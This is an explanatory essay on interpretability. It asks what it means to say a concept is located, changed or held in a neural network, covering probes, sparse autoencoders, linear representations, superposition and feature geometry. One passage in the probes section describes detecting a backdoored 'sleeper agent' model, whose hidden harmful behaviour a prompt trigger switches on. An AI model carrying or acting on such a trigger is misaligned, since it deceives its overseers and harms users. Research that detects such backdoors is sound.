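# Concepts in neural networks: when it makes sense to say they are located, changed or held

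## What researchers find inside a network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers in the field often talk about concepts. They report, for example, that a language model's concept of refusal sits in a middle layer, that further training altered its concept of harm, or that the model has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Each of these statements can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one reading may have no bearing on another. Telling the readings apart requires knowing something about what researchers measure, which is mostly lists of numbers.

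### Activations, layers and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, with a numerical weight on every connection between them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. In between, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token position. The list for one layer and one position of one input is an activation. An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a space with a thousand axes, which researchers call activation space.

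Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers do not replace the activation but add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the activation at a given layer as a sum:

activation at layer ℓ = input embedding + what layer 1 added + … + what layer ℓ added

Each token starts out as a list of numbers called the input embedding, and each layer adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Something that layer 5 added may still be there at layer 20, unless a layer in between has cancelled it, so it is hard to say that a concept is located in just one layer.

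During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to reduce a measure of error. For a language model, the first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The pretrained network continues text well but follows instructions badly, so engineers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, curated set of examples, such as conversations with good responses. Along the way they save copies of the network, called checkpoints. Since each checkpoint is a complete working network, a researcher can run the same sentence through an early one and a late one and compare the activations. Claims that a concept appeared or changed in training rest on such comparisons.

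### Directions

Some neurons come close to standing for one thing, while others respond to a mix of things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes both kinds in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons respond to curves at a particular angle, and one responds to dog heads in any pose. Another responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One possible explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack in more features than they have neurons. Because mixed neurons are common, researchers look for patterns across many neurons at once, most often a direction.

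A direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation. Suppose activations have only three numbers, and someone proposes that the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) tracks whether a text is in French. A French sentence produces the activation (1.2, 1.6, 5). Its reading along the direction is the dot product of the two lists. To calculate it, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds the products, which gives 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 + 0 × 5 = 2.0. An English sentence produces (1, −0.5, 5), which gives a reading of 0.2. The third neuron is highly active both times but contributes nothing to either reading. The first two contribute jointly, and neither would work as a French detector alone.

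Researchers can also change an activation by adding a multiple of a direction to it. Adding three times (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the English activation gives (2.8, 1.9, 5), whose dot product with the direction is 3.2, higher than the French sentence's. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the later layers then treat the text as French. It also doesn't show that the direction deserves the name "French", since a dot product with any direction gives a number.

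### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off activations. For French, the researcher would collect activations from many sentences, label each sentence by language, and let an algorithm find the direction and threshold that best separate the two groups. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, those activations contain information about the language in a form that is easy to extract. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there, since an earlier layer may carry something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. A failed probe doesn't prove that the representation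 is absent either. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that worked extremely well even though its direction had no special status. The model was a "sleeper agent", with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Researchers took the difference between its average activations on contrasting answers, such as "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. Readings along that difference separated triggered from ordinary prompts with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. The researchers' explanation was that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

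A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which a researcher trains to rewrite activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation *h* and outputs a long list of coefficients *z*, nearly all of them zero. Its dictionary *D* holds one vector for each coefficient, usually several times as many vectors as the activation has numbers. Multiplying each vector by its coefficient and adding the results should give back something close to *h*. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

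‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and λ sets its weight. In the toy example, the autoencoder might rewrite (1.2, 1.6, 5) as 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0, 0, 1). Each dictionary entry is a latent, and researchers name it by looking at the inputs on which it is most active.

This shows that the activations have a sparse decomposition and that some of its components respond to recognisable things. It doesn't show whether the network computes with those components, or whether another dictionary would have served as well. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the latents recur, though frequent and clear ones tend to be stable. *From Found to Designed* (2026) cites the same line of work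 as a sign that much of the conceptual structure recovered so far is peculiar to individual models, an inference that seems to me too quick.

The autoencoder varied in those comparisons while the model stayed the same, so the result is more directly evidence about the autoencoder than about the model.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see how the output changes. One kind adds a direction, as in the toy example. Another removes it: subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the French activation leaves (0, 0, 5), which has a reading of zero along that direction. Researchers can also patch an activation by copying in part of one from a different input. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence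 that the model had been using the information, and a probe could not have provided it. But such evidence supports only limited conclusions. For refusal, Joshi and colleagues accept the conclusion that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the conclusion that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. An intervention that has no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the model may be using another copy elsewhere. Removal can also erase other information, and that loss may be what makes the model perform worse.

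### Two uses of the word "feature"

Researchers usually call the things they find features, but they use the word both for parts of the network and for properties of its input. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples of this in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). In *Zoom In*, features are mostly parts of the network. Olah and colleagues call them "the fundamental unit of neural networks", place them in layers and say that weights connect them. But they also deny that the neuron for cats and cars responds to "some subtle shared feature", and there the feature would be something in the pictures. For Elhage, Hume and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), features are mainly properties of the input to which neurons respond, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. But they also call curve detectors, which are neurons, a feature.

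The term "feature" still has no settled definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space, while *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as human-interpretable properties that activations encode. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) is more careful than most. It defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and it gives separate names to the vector and to the number that measures the pattern's strength. Definitions that place features inside the network also differ greatly in what they require. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace, meaningful or not, while Barez and colleagues require a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally influences behaviour related to it. The claim that "the network has a feature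 for French" may therefore be nearly trivial or may need a series of experiments to support it, depending on the definition used.

Williams's remedy is to distinguish vehicle from content, as philosophers of mind do. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a neuron, a direction or a region of activation space. The content is what it represents, such as dogs or the French language. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The neuron for cats and cars is then a single vehicle with mixed content, which is not a contradiction. The distinction also separates the question of what a network represents from the question of which of its parts do the representing.

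*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a vehicle as something whose function is to encode a content. Calling something a vehicle therefore commits a researcher to a claim about its function, so a direction that a probe has found is at most a candidate vehicle. Philosophers also disagree about what gives an internal item one content and not another.

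A commenter on Williams's post thought a different ambiguity was more misleading, the one between features found through local statistics and features found through their effect on the whole computation. This is a fair point. A feature's activation pattern, in the internal sense of "feature", is the set of inputs on which it is active, and how strongly. Its use is its effect on later computation and on the output. Researchers can get activation patterns from a sparse autoencoder, but they need interventions to learn about use. For example, a latent could be active on all French text and no other text, yet have no effect on later computation or the output.

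### Three kinds of claim

The claim "The network's concept of French is in layer 12" must be about a vehicle, since French itself is a language and is not in any layer. It could mean that a probe reads the language most accurately at layer 12, that the information first enters the residual stream there, or that removing it there does the most damage to French output. Each of these could be true of a different layer. If layer 5 writes the information and layer 20 reads it, a probe at layer 12 will succeed even though layer 12 has done nothing with it. Barez and colleagues caution that although researchers have found a single direction that steers refusal, the model may encode refusal across several layers and components, so the direction may be only one of several vehicles, or only part of one.

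Someone might claim that "Fine-tuning changed the network's concept of French." Suppose that fine-tuning swaps the first two numbers of every activation, and swaps all the weights that write or read them to match. The network's output stays the same on every input. The old direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) now gives readings of 1.92 and 0.5 for the two sentences instead of 2.0 and 0.2, and the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives exactly the old readings. The vehicle has changed, but the activation pattern and the use have not. Someone who reports a changed concept should say which of these they mean. They also need an identity criterion, a rule for when a feature at one checkpoint counts as the same feature at another. Barez and colleagues warn that directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and that dictionary methods for comparing models (crosscoders among them) cannot yet distinguish a new feature from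 an old one in a new direction.

The third claim is that a model has a concept, as in "Claude has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge." Researchers found a feature that responds to the bridge inside Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when they strengthened this feature, Claude applied the bridge's name to its own physical form. But the paper also raises an old philosophical requirement, that a concept must allow for correct and incorrect application. It is not obvious that a feature meets this requirement by responding to the right inputs and affecting the output. Whether Claude has the concept depends largely on what counts as one. Barez and colleagues require only a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts. *From Found to Designed* starts from human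 concepts, which are structured and hierarchical and combine to cover new cases, and judges that the features recovered so far fall far short of them. The same feature could meet the first standard and fail the second. It is also unclear whether the feature or the whole model is supposed to have the concept.

Whether it makes sense to say that a concept in a network is located, changed or held depends on which of four views one takes of what a concept is. The first view is that a concept is a direction in activation space. The second treats features as units of an analyst's description, which depend partly on the method that produced them. The third is that a concept is an internal state whose content comes from the information it carries and how the network uses it. The fourth is that a concept is an ability of the whole system, such as the ability to sort, name and reason about dogs, rather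 than an item inside it.

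## The view that a concept is a direction

On the first of the four views, a network that has a concept of French represents French with a direction in activation space. French text would then produce activations that lie far along that direction, and later layers would detect the language by reading the activations along it. If this is right, concepts are easy to work with, because you can find one by finding a vector, read it with a dot product, and change it with an addition.

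The way networks compute gives some reason to expect concepts to be directions. Every neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a dot product. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) points out that if a property of the text lies along a direction, a single neuron in the next layer can therefore pick it out. If the network stored the property in a more complicated form, it would need more layers to extract it.

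*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to word vectors from 2013, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between "man" and "woman". The pattern was less consistent than this example suggests. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Elhage and colleagues later popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis" for the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The survey counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025, all but five of them from 2023 or later.

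An experiment on the board game Othello helps explain the enthusiasm for this view. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned to predict Othello moves, to test whether its activations encoded the board. Probes for black and white stones were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer. The network had encoded the board linearly, but the first probes were trained on the wrong property. However, researchers who are free to redefine the property after each failure may never have to report a failure.

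### Reading, steering and word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things that researchers call linear representation. In the subspace sense, the representation is the direction shared by the differences within pairs such as "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen". In the measurement sense, it is the vector a linear probe uses to read the concept. In the intervention sense, it is the vector added to an activation to change this concept and no other. These definitions alone don't guarantee that the three vectors are the same.

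Their formal account covers the last step of a language model, where the final activation meets the vocabulary. Let λ(x) be the final activation for a context x, and γ(y) a fixed vector that the model stores for each output word y. The probability of y as the next word is then

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a factor that can vary on its own, such as male versus female, and define it by pairs of words that differ only in that factor. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not causally separable, because no word can undergo both.

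Suppose that γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all the other differences are positive multiples of one vector *g*. This is the subspace sense made exact, and the measurement sense follows from it in one line:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α (λ(x) · *g*)

Here α is a positive number that depends on the word pair. Reading the activation along *g* therefore gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to scale. A trained probe may give a slightly different vector. If the French texts in its training set were mostly about men, a probe for French could also partly detect maleness, whereas the direction from word pairs would not.

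The intervention sense compares pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Switching from one to the other should change the odds of the target concept and leave all separable concepts alone. If the activations of all such pairs differ along one vector *l*, then adding a multiple of *l* raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting the odds of "King" over "king". So even in this idealized setting, a concept has two directions, *g* for reading and *l* for steering, and in general they differ.

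### Why an angle means little by itself

Researchers often treat a small angle between two directions as a sign that the concepts are related. Park and colleagues show that this isn't justified without a further choice. As a toy example, suppose the male-to-female direction among the word vectors is (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1). The angle between them is 45°, so someone might conclude that the model associates French with women.

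We can now replace every word vector (a, b) by (a − b, b) and every activation (p, q) by (p, p + q). The dot product of an activation with a word vector was pa + qb, and it is now p(a − b) + (p + q)b = pa + qb. The model's predictions therefore don't change. The gender direction is also still (1, 0), but the French direction has become (0, 1), so the angle between them is now 90°. The training objective depends only on the model's predictions, so it is the same for both versions. It therefore doesn't determine an inner product, the rule that fixes lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is just one such rule.

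The same toy case shows why *g* and *l* can differ. In the original coordinates, adding the gender direction (1, 0) to an activation raises the log-odds of both female words and French words by 1. The vector (1, −1) changes gender alone, because its dot product with the French direction is zero. In the new coordinates, (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), and reading and steering use the same vector.

Park and colleagues propose to choose the rule so that this always happens. Their causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts come out orthogonal, that is, at right angles. They estimate it as

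⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *v*

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The formula relies on the assumption that learning that a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French tells one almost nothing about whether it is male or female. It also isn't the only candidate. One free parameter per dimension remains, and the researchers set them all to 1 while acknowledging that they have no principle for doing so.

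They tested the account on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. For 26 concepts, the differences within word pairs lined up with the concept's estimated direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction, estimated from word pairs alone, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male-to-female direction did not. Given the prompt "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". After the researchers added enough of the female steering vector, the most likely next word became "queen", and "king" dropped out of the top five.

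The reported orthogonality between concept directions is weak evidence of anything about the concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, finds this geometry almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't appear. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can make them more so. This doesn't affect the steering results, which show a change in the output.

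*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises the point by treating the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same. If any invertible change of coordinates leaves the representation the same, then parallel word-pair differences and successful linear probes are facts about the model, but angles and lengths depend on the choice of coordinates. If only rotations leave it the same, angles are also facts about the model. A claim that fine-tuning turned a concept by 30° is therefore neither true nor false until we specify an inner product.

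### How a space holds more features than it has dimensions

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for at most 4,000 mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model presumably needs to track far more properties of text than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get around this by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal, and by relying on the fact that few features are active at once. ("Feature" here means the property of the input, and its direction is the vehicle.)

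Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Place three directions in a plane at 120° to each other:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The readings along the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative readings are interference, which arises because the directions overlap. The ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves 2, 0 and 0, the correct values for all three features, even though the activation has only two dimensions.

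The readings become inaccurate when features are active together. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 2, the activation is about (1, 1.73), and the readings after the ReLU are 1, 1 and 0. These are the right features at half strength. If all three are active equally, the three vectors cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when nothing is active, so no method of reading could tell these two cases apart.

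Such collisions are rare when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Shi and colleagues work this out for two features in one dimension, one pushing the activation to +1 and the other to −1. A ReLU readout goes wrong only if both are active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, that happens on one input in 10,000, and the ReLU readout accounts for about 99% of the variance in each feature. A linear readout never accounts for more than 50%, however rare the features are. So a linear probe can do poorly on a feature that the next layer can recover with a ReLU.

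Overlaps between directions shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. With 20 other features active at strength 1, the interference on any one reading is typically around √20 × 0.016 ≈ 0.07, which is too small to matter against a signal of 1. With 1,000 active, it is about 0.5, and the reading becomes unreliable.

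In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that a width on the order of *k*² log *m* is enough to read *m* features linearly within a fixed error when at most *k* are active at once, and that no arrangement can do much better. Squaring the number of features therefore only doubles the width in this bound, while doubling the number active at once quadruples it. Non-linear methods need a width of only about *k* log(*m*/*k*). These results show what is possible, but they don't establish that trained language models store features this way.

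The proof also gives each feature two vectors that people tend to treat as one. The network adds the feature's representation vector to the activation when the feature is present, and the probe vector is used to read the feature back. For accurate reading, the probe vector for "cat" has to be nearly orthogonal to the representation vector for "happy", but the two representation vectors can be close to each other, and so can the two probe vectors. Park and colleagues found much the same distinction between steering and reading in a different way. "The direction of the concept" is ambiguous unless one specifies which vector is meant, and the angle between two representation vectors is little evidence of whether the network can keep the features apart.

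### The Golden Gate Bridge and what came after

The best-known evidence for the view comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes sparse autoencoders trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. The largest autoencoder had 34 million latents. One of the latents, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, turned Claude's answers towards the bridge when researchers strengthened it. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, both mentions and pictures of the bridge activated it. The finding combines activation across text and images with an effect on the output, and the researchers obtained it without specifying bridges as a target in training.

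It is less certain how well the name fits the Golden Gate Bridge latent. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that researchers named the latent after the examples that activated it most strongly. Most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Superposition predicts something like this, because weak activations may be interference from other features. But the same pattern would appear if the latent represented something broader than the bridge, and its strongest examples are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

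Later work has found many more directions. Lee and colleagues list studies reporting linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. Park and colleagues' first account needed opposites, such as male and female, but "animal" has no natural opposite. Their follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represents such concepts as vectors with a length as well as a direction. It represents a category with several members as a polytope, a shape with the members' vectors at its corners. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in two newer model families. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the causal inner product and the requirement that adding one concept's vector leave the probabilities of other concepts unchanged.

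The proofs apply only to the last layer, because activations from earlier layers pass through further non-linear steps before the model uses them to score the vocabulary. But probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. One study in the survey covered refusal, truthfulness and several other behaviours in a 28-layer model, and found layer 15 the most effective. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. People often make the mistake of citing Park's theorems to support a direction in layer 15, which the theorems don't cover.

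For some relations, such as from a country to its capital, a linear map turns the activation for the subject into the activation for the answer. But researchers found no good linear map for others, such as from a company to its chief executive, although the model had learned both relations well. Merullo and colleagues found that linear maps tend to exist when the subject and answer often occur together in the training data. This frequency might be the cause, or it might only be correlated with the cause.

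### Human concepts as vectors

In *Why Concepts Are (Probably) Vectors* (2024), Piantadosi and colleagues argue, against the possible objection that a vector is the wrong kind of thing to be a concept, that human concepts are probably vectors. The format of human concepts must support judgements of similarity, sorting into categories, definitions, relations and whole theories. Cognitive scientists used to think that several of these required symbols, but Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can support all of them and that brains could plausibly implement vectors. As evidence, they point to language models and to mathematical schemes that build structured expressions out of vectors.

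If they are right, it's not a category mistake to call a vector in a network a concept. But their argument supports the claim that concepts are vectors better than the claim that each concept, such as French, is a direction. On their account, a human concept of dogs is a vector whose position relative to other vectors captures that dogs bark, resemble wolves and make good pets. In the linear representation hypothesis, a direction tracks one property, so a network's information about dogs would be spread over many directions.

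If the activation for a sentence were the sum of the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same activation, a problem cognitive scientists know well. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve this with tensor products, a scheme that Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990. Each word and each role in the sentence has a vector. The scheme multiplies every entry of a word's vector by every entry of its role's vector, then adds the results across words. With cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), "cats" as subject gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and "dogs" as object gives (0, 0, 0, 1). Their sum is (1, 0, 0, 1). Swapping the animals gives (0, 1, 1, 0), so the two sentences get different activations.

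To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted a model of exactly this form to a network's activations, replaced the real activations with the model's output and let the rest of the network run. Behaviour changed little in the cases they studied, which included seven large language models. They also edited the structure in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object, and the network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

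This picture is still linear in that the parts add up, but "cats" now contributes one vector as subject and another as object. The word's vector before the multiplication and the rule for combining it with roles stay the same. Someone looking for a single direction for cats may find the direction for cats in one role, or an average over several.

### How much of the hypothesis the evidence supports

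*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) distinguishes claims that researchers had been conflating. The weak hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong hypothesis is that all or the vast majority are. The monosemanticity assumption adds that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation.

Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported, and the findings above justify that view. Lee and colleagues object that it can't be refuted, because a defender can say that any counterexample isn't one of the "some" concepts it covers. The same is true of any claim that something exists, and a few good instances are enough to establish such a claim. The more serious limitation is that little follows from the hypothesis. For example, finding that sentiment is a direction in one model is no reason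 to assume that deception is a direction in another.

The strong hypothesis is false as a claim about *all* features, as the curved representations below show. It is hard to investigate whether it holds for the vast majority, because nobody has a list of the features a network uses. Smith also doubts that a network needs an explicit representation for everything it can do.

The evidence is weakest for the monosemanticity assumption. It doesn't follow from the other two, since every feature could be a direction even if many directions meant nothing to a human reader. Smith gives the example of the counter in a program's loop, which has a definite job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. One can understand it only by understanding the program. He also asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of breeds. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three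 directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough autoencoder might learn nine readable latents, one for each combination, which wouldn't show that the model represents colour and shape separately. In small language models, he found latents that marked nouns as singular or plural in one grammatical task, but the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested a narrower meaning.

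These distinctions matter because some researchers hoped to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. That plan depends on both the strong hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption. In a later comment on the essay, Smith judged that his general argument had been correct and that he had anticipated a move away from the strong view.

### Days of the week and other curves

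The clearest counterexamples involve features whose values have an order that does not fit on a straight line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. Seven days on a circle sit about 51° apart. Along the direction through Monday, if Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62. Distinguishing them takes a second direction, which also lets the model compute "two days later" as a rotation by 103°, taking Saturday to Monday with no special rule for the end of the week. The researchers could change the models' answers to such questions by changing activations within the circle, so the circle plays a part in producing those answers.

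Models can also represent counts along curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how a Claude model breaks lines of text at a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Curves and surfaces of this kind are called manifolds. The model compares this curve with another for the line's width to work out how much room remains. A sparse autoencoder splits such a curve into latents, each active over one stretch of it. The latents are real patterns, but a list of them omits their order along the curve.

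Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a feature may have several dimensions. Chris Olah, one of its main proponents, has suggested that "linear" should mean that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle in its own plane fits this definition, because the network adds a point from the "day" plane to the rest of the activation, and the points in that plane can form any shape.

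The reply works for circles, and probably for the counting curves. It works less well for a case that Lee and colleagues take from Csordás and colleagues, who studied GRUs, an older kind of network. There, an item's position in a sequence depends on how far its vector lies from the centre, in layers like an onion's. If scale encodes position, it can't also encode strength. The reply can also fit any data if a feature is allowed enough dimensions, since the whole activation space is a subspace of itself. Engels and colleagues partly guard against this by counting a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if it doesn't split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Someone still has to say in advance how many dimensions are allowed.

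The remaining claim is narrower than the original but easier to test. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who asserts a linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs, and say whether the claim is about formation or use. For formation, some linear map from the activations must predict the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. For use, a specified intervention on that representation must change the output as a change in the feature would.

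Whether a concept is a direction can depend on which concept is named, as the days of the week show. Along the direction through Monday, Monday has a value of 1 and no other day is above 0.62, so a threshold at 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. Monday can therefore be a direction in this model, at this layer, even though the day of the week is not. A seven-way linear probe for the day would also succeed, because each day is furthest out along its own direction. The probe would pass the formation test, but neither it nor an intervention that pushed towards Monday would reveal that the days form a circle. To find the circle, researchers had to look at all seven days together and ask how the model gets from one to the next.

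## The view that features depend on the method of description

A feature can also be understood as a unit in a description of a network, much as a climate zone is a unit in a description of a continent. Geographers can divide the same continent into five climate zones or thirty, and both maps can be accurate. On this view, the number of features in layer 12 depends on the kind of description someone wants. The activations and weights still limit which descriptions are accurate, and much of the disagreement is about how strict those limits are.

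### Blue eggs and red cubes

Suppose a vision model classifies pictures of four kinds of object: blue eggs ("bleggs"), blue cubes ("blubes"), red eggs ("reggs") and red cubes ("rubes"). A researcher runs it on twenty pictures and finds that two numbers at one layer account for most of its behaviour. One number is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the other is 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. A blegg therefore produces (1, 1) and a rube (−1, −1). The layer also carries less important information, such as whether the surface is furry. A furry surface makes the answer "blegg" slightly more likely.

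At least three descriptions fit this behaviour:

- two property features, one for colour and one for shape
- four object features, one for each kind of object
- twenty features, one for each picture

If someone had written the weights by hand to compute colour and shape, two would seem to be the right number of features. But the next layer has to turn those two numbers into one of four answers. A simple way to do this is to score "blegg" as colour + shape, "blube" as colour − shape, and so on. The weights for the "blegg" score are then (1, 1), which is the blegg direction. So the next layer reads four objects from an activation in which the earlier layers encoded two properties.

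Less important information also affects how well the activations can be reconstructed. If bleggs are usually furry and other objects aren't, an entry for bleggs can include the usual amount of fur, which separate entries for "blue" and "egg" can't do as well. A sparse autoencoder might therefore be more accurate with object features. With twenty latents, it could reconstruct the activations perfectly by memorising the pictures.

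Researchers would count features differently here partly because they mean different things by "feature". They often define features as the primitives of the algorithm the network runs, like the variables in a program. In practice, they tend to use the word for any notable property of the input that the network represents and that they can manipulate to change the output in a sensible way. In much theoretical work, researchers choose the features in advance. Elhage and colleagues, for example, chose the features of their toy models and supplied them as the input.

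The definition in terms of primitives, which sounds the most objective, assumes that the network runs one identifiable algorithm. Researchers have tested this on a small network trained to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. They first argued, after checking every possible input, that one part of the network multiplied sines and cosines. A later hypothesis was that it did this by approximating (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which equals xy. Further work found that it was approximating a trigonometric integral instead, though "it multiplies" remains a reasonable description at a coarser level. Nobody has identified the primitives of a large language model with comparable certainty.

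It may be more useful to place features on a spectrum. At one end, they are memorised data points, like the twenty pictures. In the middle, they divide the inputs into cases, like the four objects, and at the other end they are true computational primitives. Each kind of description has its uses. A network has probably just memorised celebrities' birthdays, so a list of them may be the best description available. Someone testing the vision model for errors might prefer the four objects, because if the network treats all bleggs alike, testing a few of them is enough.

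### Why a sparsity penalty favours combinations

The coefficients of a sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so a dictionary of properties needs four entries for our vision model: blue (1, 0), red (−1, 0), egg (0, 1) and cube (0, −1). This dictionary reconstructs the blegg's activation (1, 1) as 1 × blue + 1 × egg, and the coefficients add up to a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary of objects also has four entries, and its entry for bleggs is (0.71, 0.71). It reconstructs the same activation as 1.41 × blegg, for a penalty of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training will favour the dictionary of objects for its lower penalty, even if someone built the network to compute colour and shape.

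In Smith's case of three colours and three shapes, the dictionaries also differ in size, with six entries for the properties and nine for the combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, they would have 20 and 100. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain why a small autoencoder might find "blue" and "square" while a larger one, which has room for a single entry combining them, finds "blue square".

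Researchers had already noticed that a latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which they call feature splitting. In one example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting can reveal finer distinctions that the network makes, but it can also happen when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents nevertheless had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best two-latent dictionary, for every penalty weight up to about 7.

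The penalty can also create exceptions in a latent's activation pattern. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the word is "short". A dictionary with one latent for each vector would activate both latents on "short", with a penalty of 2. But if the "short" latent has the vector (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the whole activation by itself with a penalty of 1.41, and the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive on that word. This is called absorption, because the narrower latent has absorbed part of the broader one's function.

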